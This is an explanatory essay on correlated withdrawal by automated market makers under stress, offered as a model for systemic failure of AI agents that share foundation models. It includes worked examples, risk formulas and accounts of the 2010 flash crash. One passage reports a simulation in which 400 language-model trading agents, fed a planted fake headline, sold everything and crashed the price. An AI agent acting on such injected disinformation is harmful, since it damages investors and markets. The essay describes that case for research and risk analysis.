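# Correlated withdrawal by automated agents under stress as a model of systemic AI failure

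## How automated market making works, and the question about AI agents

Correlated withdrawal happens when many suppliers of a service stop supplying it at about the same time, more often than they would if each decided independently. The best-recorded cases come from financial markets. Computer programs supply most of the standing offers to buy and sell in modern markets. In several crises, most famously in the United States on 6 May 2010, many of those programs stopped making them at nearly the same time, and people who needed to sell found few buyers near the usual price.

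AI systems now write software, answer customers and place trades, and many of them run on the same few underlying models. If these systems too stopped together when conditions became unusual, the people relying on them would lose them just when they needed them. Market history may or may not be a good guide to that possibility, and judging whether it is requires some knowledge of how a market works on an ordinary day.

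### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of the unfilled orders in one security. An order to buy at a stated price is a bid, and an order to sell at a stated price is an offer. If a share's highest bid is $99.99 and its lowest offer is $100.01, the two-cent gap between them is the spread. The depth is the number of shares bid for or offered at or near those prices. Traders call a market liquid when they can trade a lot at once without moving the price much, which requires plenty of depth.

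Now somebody wants to sell 1,000 shares immediately. The exchange fills the order from the highest bid first, then the next highest, and so on. The table shows the bids before and after professional traders cancel theirs. On the left, their bids account for 1,100 of the 1,200 shares bid for at the top three prices. On the right, only other investors' bids remain.

| Bid price | Shares bid for, full book | Shares sold | Shares bid for, after cancellations | Shares sold |
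|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| $99.98 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| $99.97 | 500 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| $99.50 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| $98.00 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| $95.00 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

With the full book, the seller collects $99,980 and the last share goes for $99.97. After the cancellations the same order brings in $97,298, and the last share goes for $95.00, about 5% below the best bid of a moment earlier. There was no news about the company, and the seller did nothing different. The order also used up every remaining bid, so the next person who wants to sell has nobody to sell to until new bids arrive. (Real order books are much longer and the same share usually trades on several exchanges, but the arithmetic is the same.)

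### Who posts the bids

The professional traders in the example are market makers. They continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker that buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01 keeps two cents a share, provided the price has not moved in between.

Investors rely on market makers mostly because of timing. A pension fund that wants to sell 1,000 shares at 10:31 will rarely find another investor who wants to buy 1,000 of the same shares at that moment. A market maker buys them immediately and resells them when a buyer arrives. Without a market maker, the fund has to wait or accept a price low enough to attract someone who hadn't planned to buy.

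For most of the twentieth century, the firms that made markets in stocks had a duty to do so. The New York Stock Exchange assigned each stock to a specialist, a firm on the trading floor that had to keep trading orderly, if necessary by buying or selling with its own money. Nasdaq relied on competing dealers, who had to quote prices for both buying and selling. Electronic trading undid much of this arrangement. Spreads shrank to about a cent in the most heavily traded stocks, the exchange floor lost its advantage, and firms whose programs could revise thousands of quotes a second took over most of the business. In 2008 the New York exchange replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", who still have some duties. Voluntary liquidity providers trade alongside them, acting as market makers without any duty to continue.

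The group that supplies liquidity has widened further. IESE's *Market liquidity* (2026), a business-school article on research by the economists Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives, lists algorithmic traders among the suppliers. It adds that hedge funds and portfolio managers, who normally use up liquidity, can supply it when they have enough information. This helps on a normal day, but some of these suppliers may scale back when they struggle to interpret market conditions, and a significant share of the market's capacity to absorb orders depends on them.

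The older system was not safe either, because a duty to quote is only as useful as the price it requires. For a long time, dealers on some exchanges could satisfy that duty with a bid far below the market. The $95.00 bid in the table is a real bid, but it helps the seller very little.

### AI agents and the models behind them

A typical market-making program takes in prices and orders, applies formulas and statistical models that its owners wrote for that one purpose, and sends out quotes. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions over several steps with little human direction. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) described three stages of development: around 2020, systems that produced content on request; from late 2024, systems trained to reason through a request; and now, systems that chain actions together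 by themselves. An agent told to keep someone's savings in companies with little debt could read the accounts, compare the companies, place the orders and check again the next morning.

Most such agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many separate products use. Training a leading one is so expensive that few companies do it. Others pay for access to a finished model, or download one, and add instructions, data and tools. The same model can therefore produce the decisions of a bank's research assistant, a shop's help desk and a broker's trading agent.

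Trading agents can have more in common than their underlying model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied agents that run on large language models. They observe that builders copy a few published designs, which share news feeds as well as models, so one shock reaches many agents at once. The most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars work like bookmarks, so the count measures interest in the design and is only weak evidence of how much money is traded with it.

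### How much AI agents trade today

As far as outsiders can tell, professional firms give AI agents little direct control over trading. The most detailed account is *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, based on discussions with its members. Many firms automate most of their trading decisions, but AI usually supplies only one component, such as a forecast of price or volume, an estimate of liquidity, or a recommendation about which exchange to use. Conventional code then makes the trades under the supervision of human traders, and limits on price and order size apply outside the AI component. The members knew of no one using generative AI, the family that includes language models, to trade directly. However, the review's sample uses of AI include forecasting the prices at which to make markets, so narrower kinds of AI already have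 a place in market making.

Breeden similarly concluded in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, so the two count as one piece of evidence, which consists of firms describing their own practice. Bruce (2026) reported for Reuters that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had judged on 1 April that firms were not yet using agentic tools in ways that pose systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly. The committee also asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to a letter from the Bank to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

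Ordinary investors have moved faster. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts by late September. It then introduced agents inside its own app for people with no technical knowledge. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers. In the demonstration he saw, the user chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so many accounts would rely on few models. One of the OpenAI models is free until the end of the year, which will presumably lead many beginners to choose it.

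Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes agents as "transacting" that often, which is a stronger claim, since an agent can use a tool to look up market data without buying anything. Thirty million uses across 150,000 accounts is about 200 per account per day, which looks more like constant checking than trading.

The sums of money are small too. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held over $250 million, according to a translation published by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Customers held nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, so agentic accounts held roughly one dollar in every 1,600. By default, customers must also approve each trade, although they can turn this setting off.

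Another reason not to read too much into these accounts is that their agents are not yet market makers. An agent that follows an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" uses liquidity that somebody else supplies. If all of Robinhood's agents stopped trading tomorrow, their owners would be annoyed, but other investors would probably notice very little. The effect could be larger if they all sold at once. Today's retail agents are therefore mostly evidence about how quickly agents spread and how few models they run on.

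### What counts as withdrawal

Withdrawal here means that an agent stops or sharply cuts the service it normally supplies. A market maker that replaces a bid for 300 shares at $99.99 with a bid for 10 shares at $95.00 has effectively withdrawn, even though it still has an order in the book. Withdrawal does not imply a malfunction, since the program may be doing exactly what its owner wanted. The withdrawals that matter most happen under stress, meaning conditions outside the range that an agent's builders designed or trained it for, such as a burst of volatility or demand.

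Withdrawal is correlated when market makers are absent together more often than they would be by chance. Suppose that five market makers quote a share and that each is absent for one minute in every hundred. If their absences are independent, all five are missing together in 0.01⁵ of all minutes, or one minute in ten billion. At 390 minutes to an American trading day, that is about once in 100,000 years. If all five leave on the same signal, they are missing together for one minute in a hundred, or about four minutes every day. Each firm is absent equally often in both cases, so an inspector who examined the firms one by one would find no difference. The definition does not specify the cause. A single event may have reached all five, they may follow the same rule, or one departure may have prompted the next.

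Much writing about "AI flash crashes" covers something other than withdrawal. Roberts imagines trading agents that confer with one another and move en masse into or out of an asset. Agents that move out of an asset are selling it, so they are still in the market. Wang and Saxena ran a simulation in which 400 agents read one fake headline, sold everything they held and crashed the price in every run. Those agents took a wrong action, and the scenario involved deliberate harm because somebody had planted the headline. Wang and Saxena also cite Ng's classification, which divides AI-driven flash crashes into herding, error cascades and disinformation but has no separate category for suppliers who leave.

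These cases can look the same on a price chart. In the table above, the price falls to $95.00 whether 1,000 shares are sold after the cancellations or 2,100 are sold into the full book. Missing buyers caused the first fall and heavy selling caused the second, but distinguishing them requires a record of the individual orders and cancellations.

This difference affects which remedy is appropriate. Wang and Saxena found that an automatic freeze on orders, triggered without input from the model, removed the crashes in their simulation. That makes sense for agents that are selling in error, but freezing agents that supply the bids causes the withdrawal one wants to prevent. An AI agent that handles hospital referrals or customer payments resembles the market maker because other people need it to keep working, and stopping it can itself cause harm.

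Trading algorithms have been through several crises, and exchanges kept detailed records of what they did. Widely deployed AI agents have no comparable history. We may be able to learn how AI agents could fail from how trading algorithms behaved in those crises. That depends on why market makers withdraw, how many withdrew in those crises, and whether the same reasons would apply to agents that share a model but do quite different work.

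## Why automated market makers stop quoting, and why they stop together

A market maker that earns two cents on a share loses the profit from about fifty ordinary round trips if it buys a share at $99.99 and the price falls by a dollar before it can resell. Virtu, an American market-making firm that trades more than 50,000 securities, says in its annual report for 2025 that its profit per trade "is not significant". A firm like this makes money by trading in very high volume and avoiding the few trades that lose a lot. Most of its reasons to stop quoting involve avoiding those trades.

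### Trading against people who know more

Somebody who sells to a market maker at $99.99 may need the cash, or may have just learned that the company is in trouble. The market maker usually can't tell which. Economists call this problem adverse selection. A standing offer attracts people who know it is a bad deal for whoever made it. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that adverse selection is enough to create a spread even if the market maker has no costs and competition cuts its expected profit to zero, because its gains from customers with no special information have to cover its losses to the others.

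In a simple version of the model, a share is worth either 100 + d or 100 − d, with equal probability. A fraction m of the traders who arrive know which, and they buy if the value is high and sell if it is low. The rest buy or sell with equal probability, for reasons unrelated to the share's value.

Suppose that the next trader buys. The chance of a purchase is m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2, if the value is high, and (1 − m)/2 if it is low. High and low values were equally likely beforehand, so after a purchase the market maker should put a probability of (1 + m)/2 on the high value. The share's expected value is then

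100 + d(1 + m)/2 − d(1 − m)/2 = 100 + md.

The market maker therefore breaks even selling at 100 + md and, by the same reasoning, buying at 100 − md. The half-spread, the distance from the midpoint to either quote, is md.

On a quiet day, with d = 1 and m = 0.1, the half-spread is 0.10. If the company is about to announce something important and many traders have an idea of what it is, d might be 5 and m might be 0.4. The half-spread is then 2.00, twenty times as wide.

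Ordinary traders may not pay that much. Suppose they will pay at most 1.50. If the market maker sets its half-spread at 1.50, it loses 3.50 to each of the four informed traders in every ten, or 14 in total, and earns only 9 from the other six. If it widens to 2.00, those six stay away and it loses 3.00 to each informed trader who remains. The only quotes that don't lose money are so wide that nobody trades, so the market shuts.

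Glosten and Milgrom point out that a shutdown of this kind feeds on itself, because trades are one of the ways information gets into prices. In the example, three purchases in a row would leave the market maker about 93% sure that the value was high. A closed market has no trades to learn from. It stays closed until the informed traders go away or the news comes out by some other route. (Learning also complicates the rule that more informed traders mean a wider spread. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) argues that the rule needs modifying once the spread can change over time.)

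The shutdown can happen only if ordinary traders can stay away. If they would trade at any price, some spread is always wide enough for the market maker to break even, and Glosten and Milgrom show that the market then cannot close. People who have to sell in a crisis are in roughly this position, so they can get a price, but it may be a terrible one.

Glosten and Milgrom also suggested that everyone in their example could be better off if the market maker had to accept losses on some trades and could recoup them on others. One way to arrange this is to give a firm some monopoly power and limit its spread. The old specialists had a somewhat similar arrangement. Voluntary liquidity providers don't, so each has good reason to stop quoting as soon as the next trade looks likely to lose money.

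### Limits on inventory, losses and borrowing

A market maker may also stop because it already holds too much. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report on the crash of 6 May 2010 by the staffs of the two American market regulators. According to the report, high-frequency traders in the E-mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index, typically traded very large numbers of contracts, but their combined holdings did not exceed three or four thousand in either direction. The fund whose selling set off the crash had 75,000 contracts to sell. Even without any panic, the high-frequency firms would have kept about a twentieth of such an order and passed the rest on to somebody else.

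Limits on losses and volatility can restrict a firm's trading before it has lost anything. Many firms, including Virtu, monitor their value at risk, which is the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, such as one day in a hundred. Suppose a firm caps this figure at $1 million. If daily price moves follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, the firm can hold about $43 million of shares. If the standard deviation rises to 4%, it can hold less than $11 million. A firm that was near its cap now has to sell about three-quarters of its position and can't bid for more.

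Firms that borrow also face limits set by their lenders. A lender demands margin, a cushion of the borrower's own money, and usually demands more when prices become volatile. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, simulated a market in which ten market makers withdraw quotes as volatility raises their margin requirements. The market also contains thirty investors who have bought with borrowed money and must sell when their own money falls below a minimum share of what they hold.

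How far the price can drop before an investor's first forced sale is easy to work out. An investor with leverage L holds L dollars of the asset for every dollar of their own. If the price falls by a fraction x, the holding is worth L(1 − x) and the investor has 1 − Lx left. Setting the second amount equal to a minimum share k of the first gives

x = (1/L − k)/(1 − k).

Novotny calls this the margin buffer. With leverage of 8 and a minimum share of 5%, the buffer is 7.9%. If the lender raises the minimum to 10%, the buffer shrinks to 2.8%, the same as for an investor with leverage of about 13 under the old minimum. A lender that raises the minimum during a crisis may therefore cause the forced sales it fears. In Novotny's simulations, tighter margin requirements were as destabilising as higher leverage.

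The same rise in volatility can cause both forced sales and withdrawals, so forced sellers may arrive just as market makers are cancelling their bids.

### Pauses when the data look wrong

A price that drops 5% in a minute could mean a crash or a broken data feed. A program that trades on false prices can lose a lot of money before anyone notices, so firms build in automatic pauses. Several trading systems paused this way on 6 May 2010, and the people in charge then had to decide whether to restart them.

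The firms told regulators that they had considered whether the prices were real, how close they were to their position and loss limits, and whether their systems could handle the volume of orders. They also worried that exchanges would cancel some trades afterwards. A firm that buys a share at $60 and resells it at $62 makes $2, but if the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own. Many types of security were also falling at the same time, and a number of firms feared a cataclysm that they had not yet heard about and that their strategies could not handle.

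This last fear is an understandable reason for one firm to stop quoting. It becomes a problem when every firm reasons this way, because they all treat falling prices as evidence that they should stop, and their stopping makes prices fall further.

Automated market makers can also stop quoting faster than they can resume. At Virtu, some of the controls that check outgoing orders can trigger a "strategy lockdown". The program can stop in a fraction of a second, but someone must then reset the strategy by hand once they are satisfied that it is safe. Virtu acknowledges that its approach to risk can prevent it from earning outsized returns in extremely volatile markets, and considers this a necessary trade-off. So although the prospect of high profits in a crisis should in theory encourage market makers to keep quoting, it may not be enough.

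*Radical Complexity*, an essay on complexity and financial markets, argues that managing the risks of market making makes liquidity unstable whether people or machines do the work. It adds that high-frequency trading has made spreads much narrower and, apart from glitches and bugs, has not made large price jumps more frequent.

### Common shocks, common rules and contagion

These reasons explain why one firm stops. For many firms to stop together, something has to link their decisions.

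Market makers may stop quoting together because of a common shock, meaning one outside event that reaches every firm. If an exchange's data feed fails, firms that have nothing else in common will all stop quoting. They may also stop together because many of them share a rule, such as a threshold or model. If ten firms calculate value at risk with the same formula from the same price history, they will all reach their limits in the same minute, perhaps because of a modest rise in volatility that firms with other formulas would have ignored. A third possible cause is contagion, in which one firm's exit makes the next more likely. When one firm cancels its bids, the next large sale moves the price further, measured volatility rises, and another firm reaches its limit.

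*Crowded Trades, Market Clustering, and Price Instability* reviews economic research on joint trading by firms that face similar funding shocks, hold overlapping portfolios or answer to the same outside requirements. Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, includes imitation, unwarranted quantitative models and pro-cyclical regulation among the feedback loops that could help explain crises. A supervisor who requires every firm to use the same prudent risk limit may make each firm safer but also give them all a common rule that could lead them to withdraw together.

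Even a shared belief can make liquidity disappear, without a wave of buying to use it up. In the model in *Liquidity Effects of Trading Frequency* (2015), when sellers all expect the price to rise, they increase their asking prices together, sometimes by more than the expected rise, until buyers no longer find it worthwhile to trade. The market becomes more sensitive to such shifts in expectations when agents can trade more often.

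Real episodes probably combine all of these causes: a shock hits, shared rules make some firms withdraw, and their withdrawal leads others to do the same. Separating the causes is still useful, because giving firms different risk models would weaken the effect of a common rule but would not reduce their dependence on a shared data feed.

### Ten firms and a bad minute

Suppose ten firms quote the same share and each is absent for 5% of all minutes. If their absences are independent, all ten are absent at the same time in 0.05¹⁰ of minutes, which is about one minute in 10¹³, or one in roughly 100 million years of trading.

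Now suppose that 4% of minutes are stressed and that each firm is absent in a stressed minute with probability 0.9. For a firm to be absent 5% of the time overall, it must also be absent in about 1.5% of calm minutes. All ten are then absent in 0.04 × 0.9¹⁰ of all minutes, or about 1.4%. That averages more than five minutes per trading day, although in practice the minutes would cluster on bad days.

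In this example, each firm has a one-in-ten chance of continuing to quote under stress, independently of the others, so the firms aren't copying one another or all responding the same way. The market normally has nearly ten firms quoting. In stressed minutes it has only one on average, and in about 35% of those minutes it has none.

One might hope to solve the problem by adding more firms. A standard result in statistics explains why this has limited value. Let each of N agents take an action with variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. In this example the action is 1 if a firm is absent and 0 if it is present. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances, each s², and N(N − 1) covariances, each rs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

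[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²]/N² = (1 − r)s²/N + rs².

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second doesn't change. If r is positive, you can think of each action as the sum of a part that all the agents share and a part that is the agent's own. When you average the actions, the agents' own parts partly cancel, but the shared part remains unchanged because it is the same for every agent.

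In the ten-firm example, s² is 0.0475 and r is about 0.63. The standard deviation of the share of firms absent is 18 percentage points, compared with 7 if the firms were independent. Increasing the number of firms to 1,000 would reduce it only to 17 points with the correlation, compared with 0.7 points under independence.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) study trading agents built on language models. They apply this formula to the part of an agent's trading that is not a response to mispricing, and they found that the correlation between models was positive.

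However, the formula summarizes the relationship between agents in one number, r, which is an average over calm and stressed periods. The agents' behavior in the worst minutes matters most for withdrawal, and it can differ greatly between markets with the same r. In every row of the table below, each firm is absent 5% of the time.

| How the ten firms' absences arise | Correlation between two firms | All ten absent |
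|---|---|---|
| Independent in every minute | 0 | Once in 10¹³ minutes |
| 4% of minutes are stressed, and each firm then leaves with probability 0.9 | 0.63 | 14 minutes in 1,000 |
| Every firm leaves in 0.1% of minutes; otherwise independent | 0.02 | 1 minute in 1,000 |
| Each firm is absent in 2% of minutes half the time and 8% the other half | 0.02 | Once in about 190 billion minutes |

The markets in the last two rows have nearly the same small correlation, about 0.02. The one with rare but total exits loses all its market makers about once every two and a half trading days, while the one whose absence rate drifts between 2% and 8% would do so about once in two million years.

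Estimating r from calm periods makes the problem worse. In the market with 4% stressed minutes, the firms' absences are independent during calm minutes, so an analyst with only calm data would estimate r at zero and conclude that all ten firms would almost never leave together. Correcting that estimate requires data from stressed minutes, which may be scarce.

### When one exit causes the next

So far, the stressed minutes have had causes outside the agents. With contagion, the agents produce some of the stress, and the usual risk measures may not detect this. Aldridge (2026) studied this in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

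Traders in the model trade against a pool of assets that sets its price by a fixed formula, as on some cryptocurrency exchanges. Cryptocurrency traders call this pool an "automated market maker", but it always gives a price, so it cannot withdraw as a firm can. Each period's price change is the sum of random news and a push of fixed size from traders who react to the previous change. If most of these traders follow the herd, they push the price further in the same direction and the market is self-reinforcing. If most are arbitrageurs, who in this model trade against the last move, the market is self-correcting.

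Aldridge proved that volatility and value at risk cannot distinguish these two markets. The previous change was equally likely to be up or down, so the push is too, whichever way the traders respond to that change. Over a single period, the two markets therefore have exactly the same distribution of price changes, including the same frequency of large losses. If the same number of traders are active, the markets also have the same volume.

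Runs of falling prices last longer in the self-reinforcing market than in the self-correcting one. When the push is one standard deviation of the news, a fall is followed by another fall 84% of the time in the self-reinforcing market and 16% of the time in the self-correcting one. The average run of falls lasts 6.3 periods in the first market and 1.2 in the second. This difference would matter a great deal to a market maker that has just bought.

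Detecting a self-reinforcing market requires looking at the order of price changes as well as their size. The simplest test is to count how often a change has the same direction as the one before. If this happens more than half the time, the market is probably self-reinforcing. By Aldridge's bound, 27 periods are enough for the test to be right with 95% probability when the self-reinforcing push is one standard deviation of the news, and about 2,700 are enough when the push is a tenth as large. No other test can reduce the number of periods needed by more than a constant factor.

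Aldridge also found that examining agents one at a time can mislead. A herd-follower in the model sells as soon as the price falls. This lengthens the whole market's bad spells but limits the herd-follower's own to two periods, so it looks like a brief source of trouble when examined alone.

Real prices fit this model less closely. In a companion study of hourly cryptocurrency data, price moves showed no clear tendency to continue or reverse from one hour to the next. Bad hours still came in clusters because volatility rises and falls in waves, a pattern the model leaves out. Aldridge therefore recommends controlling for volatility before applying these tests, which are still more promising than the usual risk measures.

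Aldridge then adds market makers, which makes the model more relevant to withdrawal. These firms take the other side of the herd's trades, earn a spread and hold the position for one period. They lose money when the trend continues. Their trading also dampens new trends, so each firm that leaves makes the business more dangerous for the rest, which is a fairly pure form of contagion.

Speculators who ride the trend trade against the market makers. The more money the speculators have, the longer trends last, until the spread no longer covers the market makers' losses. In Aldridge's worked example, this happens when speculative capital reaches 0.51, in units where the herd's trading is 0.3. All the market makers then leave together, and the average run of price falls lengthens from 3.0 periods to 3.4.

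Once market makers have left, returning is profitable only when speculative capital falls below 0.21. A drop to 0.50 is not enough because, without other market makers to dampen trends, a returning firm would face a worse market than the one it left. This is hysteresis, meaning that the system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. The gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning is 0.30, which equals the amount of herd trading the market makers used to absorb, so the more a market relied on them, the harder it is to get them back. In a simulation where the agents learned from their profits and losses, the gap was wider, with market makers leaving at about 0.6 and returning at about 0.1.

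Because of hysteresis, a withdrawal may continue after its cause is removed. The withdrawal is sudden partly because Aldridge's model gives every market maker the same spread and the same losses, so they all stop quoting together. Firms with different costs would presumably leave more gradually, although each departure would still make things harder for the rest.

Other models differ on how abrupt such a collapse should be. Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, found in market data that liquidity tends to fall after volatility and strong price trends. In their simulated order book, liquidity crises become certain once this feedback passes a critical strength. If real markets work this way, they must either be just below the critical point or cross it occasionally. In Novotny's simulations, the probability of a crisis rose smoothly, with no sharp threshold.

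Novotny also gives the best reason not to assume that joint withdrawal leads to disaster. An earlier paper in the same series found that when market makers withdrew together, the order book thinned but no crisis started, as long as other traders kept placing orders near the asset's underlying value. With this anchoring fully in place, a burst of outside selling set off some forced sales, and the price then recovered. Without it, and with investors heavily leveraged, one side of the book was empty for about two-thirds of all events, even with no outside shock. These results come from simulations of a single stylized market, so the numbers should not be taken literally, but they suggest that the damage from a joint exit depends heavily on whether anyone else is ready to buy when the price is obviously too low.

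### Trading without seeing the order flow

Other buyers can help only if they know they are needed. Cespa and Vives (2026) argue in *Market opacity and fragility* that markets become fragile when traders cannot see the order flow, the buying and selling that is moving the price.

The model has two rounds of trading. In each round, a new group of investors arrives with risks to hedge, and dealers absorb the orders that the investors cannot match among themselves. If the first group sells heavily and the second group can see this, some of the second group will buy, since they can tell that the price is low only because of temporary selling pressure.

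If the second group can't see the earlier selling, it can't trade to offset it, and its own sales may add to it. The price becomes harder to predict, and the dealers have to absorb the imbalance alone. When the market is opaque enough and the dealers are cautious enough, the market can be either liquid or illiquid under the same underlying conditions. A rise in uncertainty can then move it from liquid to illiquid.

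In most theories of fragile liquidity, the problem lies with the suppliers, who may run short of funds or lack information about prices. Cespa and Vives find a harmful loop among the people who demand liquidity. Higher trading costs normally make investors trade less, which calms the market. But in an opaque market, the investors who face the highest costs can be the ones who trade most intensely. Part of a crisis may therefore come from customers who rush to get out when trading is most expensive, rather than from market makers who withdraw.

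In the model, when transparency is low, liquidity can collapse if even a few dealers who are normally always present drop out, for example after a cyberattack. More such dealers or more transparency would raise total welfare. The gains go to investors who need to hedge, while the dealers may end up worse off.

Opacity can also help synchronize exits. If a public data feed slows down, the traders who rely on it all lose sight of the order flow at once, a common shock that comes from the market's own infrastructure. A consolidated tape, which combines trading data from different venues into a single feed, might help. Britain introduced one for bonds in June 2026. Stock exchanges had resisted consolidated tapes because they feared losing revenue from selling data. The United States has long had a consolidated tape and has still had flash crashes, so IESE's article on the research claims only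 that reliable data make a liquidity shortage less likely to become a crisis.

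## Four market disruptions: who stayed and who left

For three of the four disruptions below, investigators had records that distinguished between kinds of trader. They found that some automated firms stopped trading, others kept quoting but in much smaller sizes, and others went on trading in ways that pushed the price further. Models of withdrawal usually simplify this by treating market makers as one group that leaves together.

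### 6 May 2010: share-index futures, then shares

American markets were already volatile on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, and liquidity was thinning. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this account from a joint staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

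On the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts had traded in an average minute. At that pace the program would have sold roughly 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours, but it finished in about 19 minutes. When intermediaries buy contracts and quickly resell them, volume rises even if no investor wants to hold more, and a program that follows volume then sells faster. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official about the investigation, explains that the lack of limits on price and time let the order run much faster than one might have expected. Investors who wanted to buy and hold could not keep up.

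The E-mini's order book started the day with bids for about 100,000 contracts. By mid-afternoon there were fewer than 50,000, and by 2:40 there were 15,000. Over about the next four minutes, bids fell to about 1,000 contracts and the price dropped by more than 5%.

However, depth close to the current price had been stable all morning and for most of the afternoon, and the spread stayed very tight even as prices fell. The bids that disappeared earlier were further down the book. A trader who watched only the spread and the best few prices would have seen a fairly healthy market until shortly before it collapsed. Berman concluded that volume and the spread are not always good indicators of liquidity.

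At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Its system does this when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) would move the price more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading restarted. Prices steadied almost at once, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though nobody can know what would have happened without it.

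CME Group, the exchange's owner, said its futures market had stayed orderly throughout. It pointed out that between about 2:45 and 2:50, the E-mini's price range was as small as a fifth of that of SPDRs, an exchange-traded fund that follows the same index. But most of those minutes came after the pause, so the comparison is weak evidence that the market was orderly during the collapse just before it.

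Many individual shares traded at extreme prices while the futures were recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny or less. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest American companies, was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, when almost 500,000 of its shares changed hands. As Berman put it, there was not $25 million in the whole market to buy its shares at a 23% discount. The shares rose by more than 25% over the next five minutes.

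The firms' explanations, which included risk limits and doubts about their data, account for a general retreat. Berman added that their automatic pauses started at different times and worked in different ways. He compared the result to a stadium where people can't see because half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, though they could see if everyone did the same. The correlated withdrawal emptied the order books, but it wasn't synchronised enough to stop trading, so customers' orders kept executing against the absurd bids that remained. A complete halt would probably have been better for those customers.

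### Did the fastest traders leave?

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day but held little. To qualify, an account's end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its trading volume over the three days before the crash, and its holdings could not vary much during the day. They classed the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the others, about 189 on an average day, as market makers, although nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to quote.

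The study estimated, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. While prices were falling on 6 May, this relationship was statistically hard to distinguish from that of the previous three days for the high-frequency traders, but it changed significantly for the slower market makers. Over the whole day, the high-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual.

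This is good evidence that the fastest firms kept trading, but much weaker evidence that they kept supplying liquidity, because the data covered only completed trades. A firm that cancelled most of its bids but kept trading could look the same as one that left its bids in place.

These firms were also unusual market makers. Nearly half of their volume came from orders that traded against someone else's existing bid or offer. On the days before the crash, they made 34% of all such purchases but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts traded before the best offer rose. Kirilenko and colleagues think this pattern fits trading against out-of-date quotes better than traditional market making. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. The slower market makers kept the contracts they had bought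 until after the pause.

In the stock market, Berman's colleagues found that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for about their usual share of trading volume. These firms became net aggressive sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, roughly in line with everyone else, and their activity dropped considerably after that, when individual stocks were crashing. So the fastest traders did not start the crash, but many of them seem to have pulled back from trading stocks during its worst part.

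They held so few contracts at a time that they could hardly have stopped it in any case. While prices were falling, investors building short positions sold nearly 34,000 more contracts than investors building long positions bought. Other traders who could hold larger positions bought most of the excess, probably because many of them were arbitrageurs. An arbitrageur could buy cheap futures and immediately sell the corresponding shares or an index fund, which passed the selling on to a bigger market.

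Menkveld and Yueshen argue in another paper called *The Flash Crash* that this link between markets broke. They write in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that share prices stopped lining up across trading venues just before the crash. The stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. Without arbitrage, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one venue, even if there are plenty elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and arbitrage may have failed partly because prices were already moving too fast. Even so, the most damaging departure that afternoon may have been that of arbitrageurs rather than market makers.

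### 15 October 2014: US government bonds

The disruption in US government bonds in 2014 went in the opposite direction. Prices shot up, and the orders that went missing were offers to sell. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises.)

The *Joint Staff Report* (2015), by staff at the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies, reconstructs the morning. At 8:30, the government published retail sales figures slightly below forecasts. Based on past reactions, such a surprise should have lowered the yield on the ten-year bond by about 2 basis points (0.02 percentage points), but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes. Between 9:33 and 9:39, with no news, it dropped by another 16, and by 9:45 it had climbed most of the way back.

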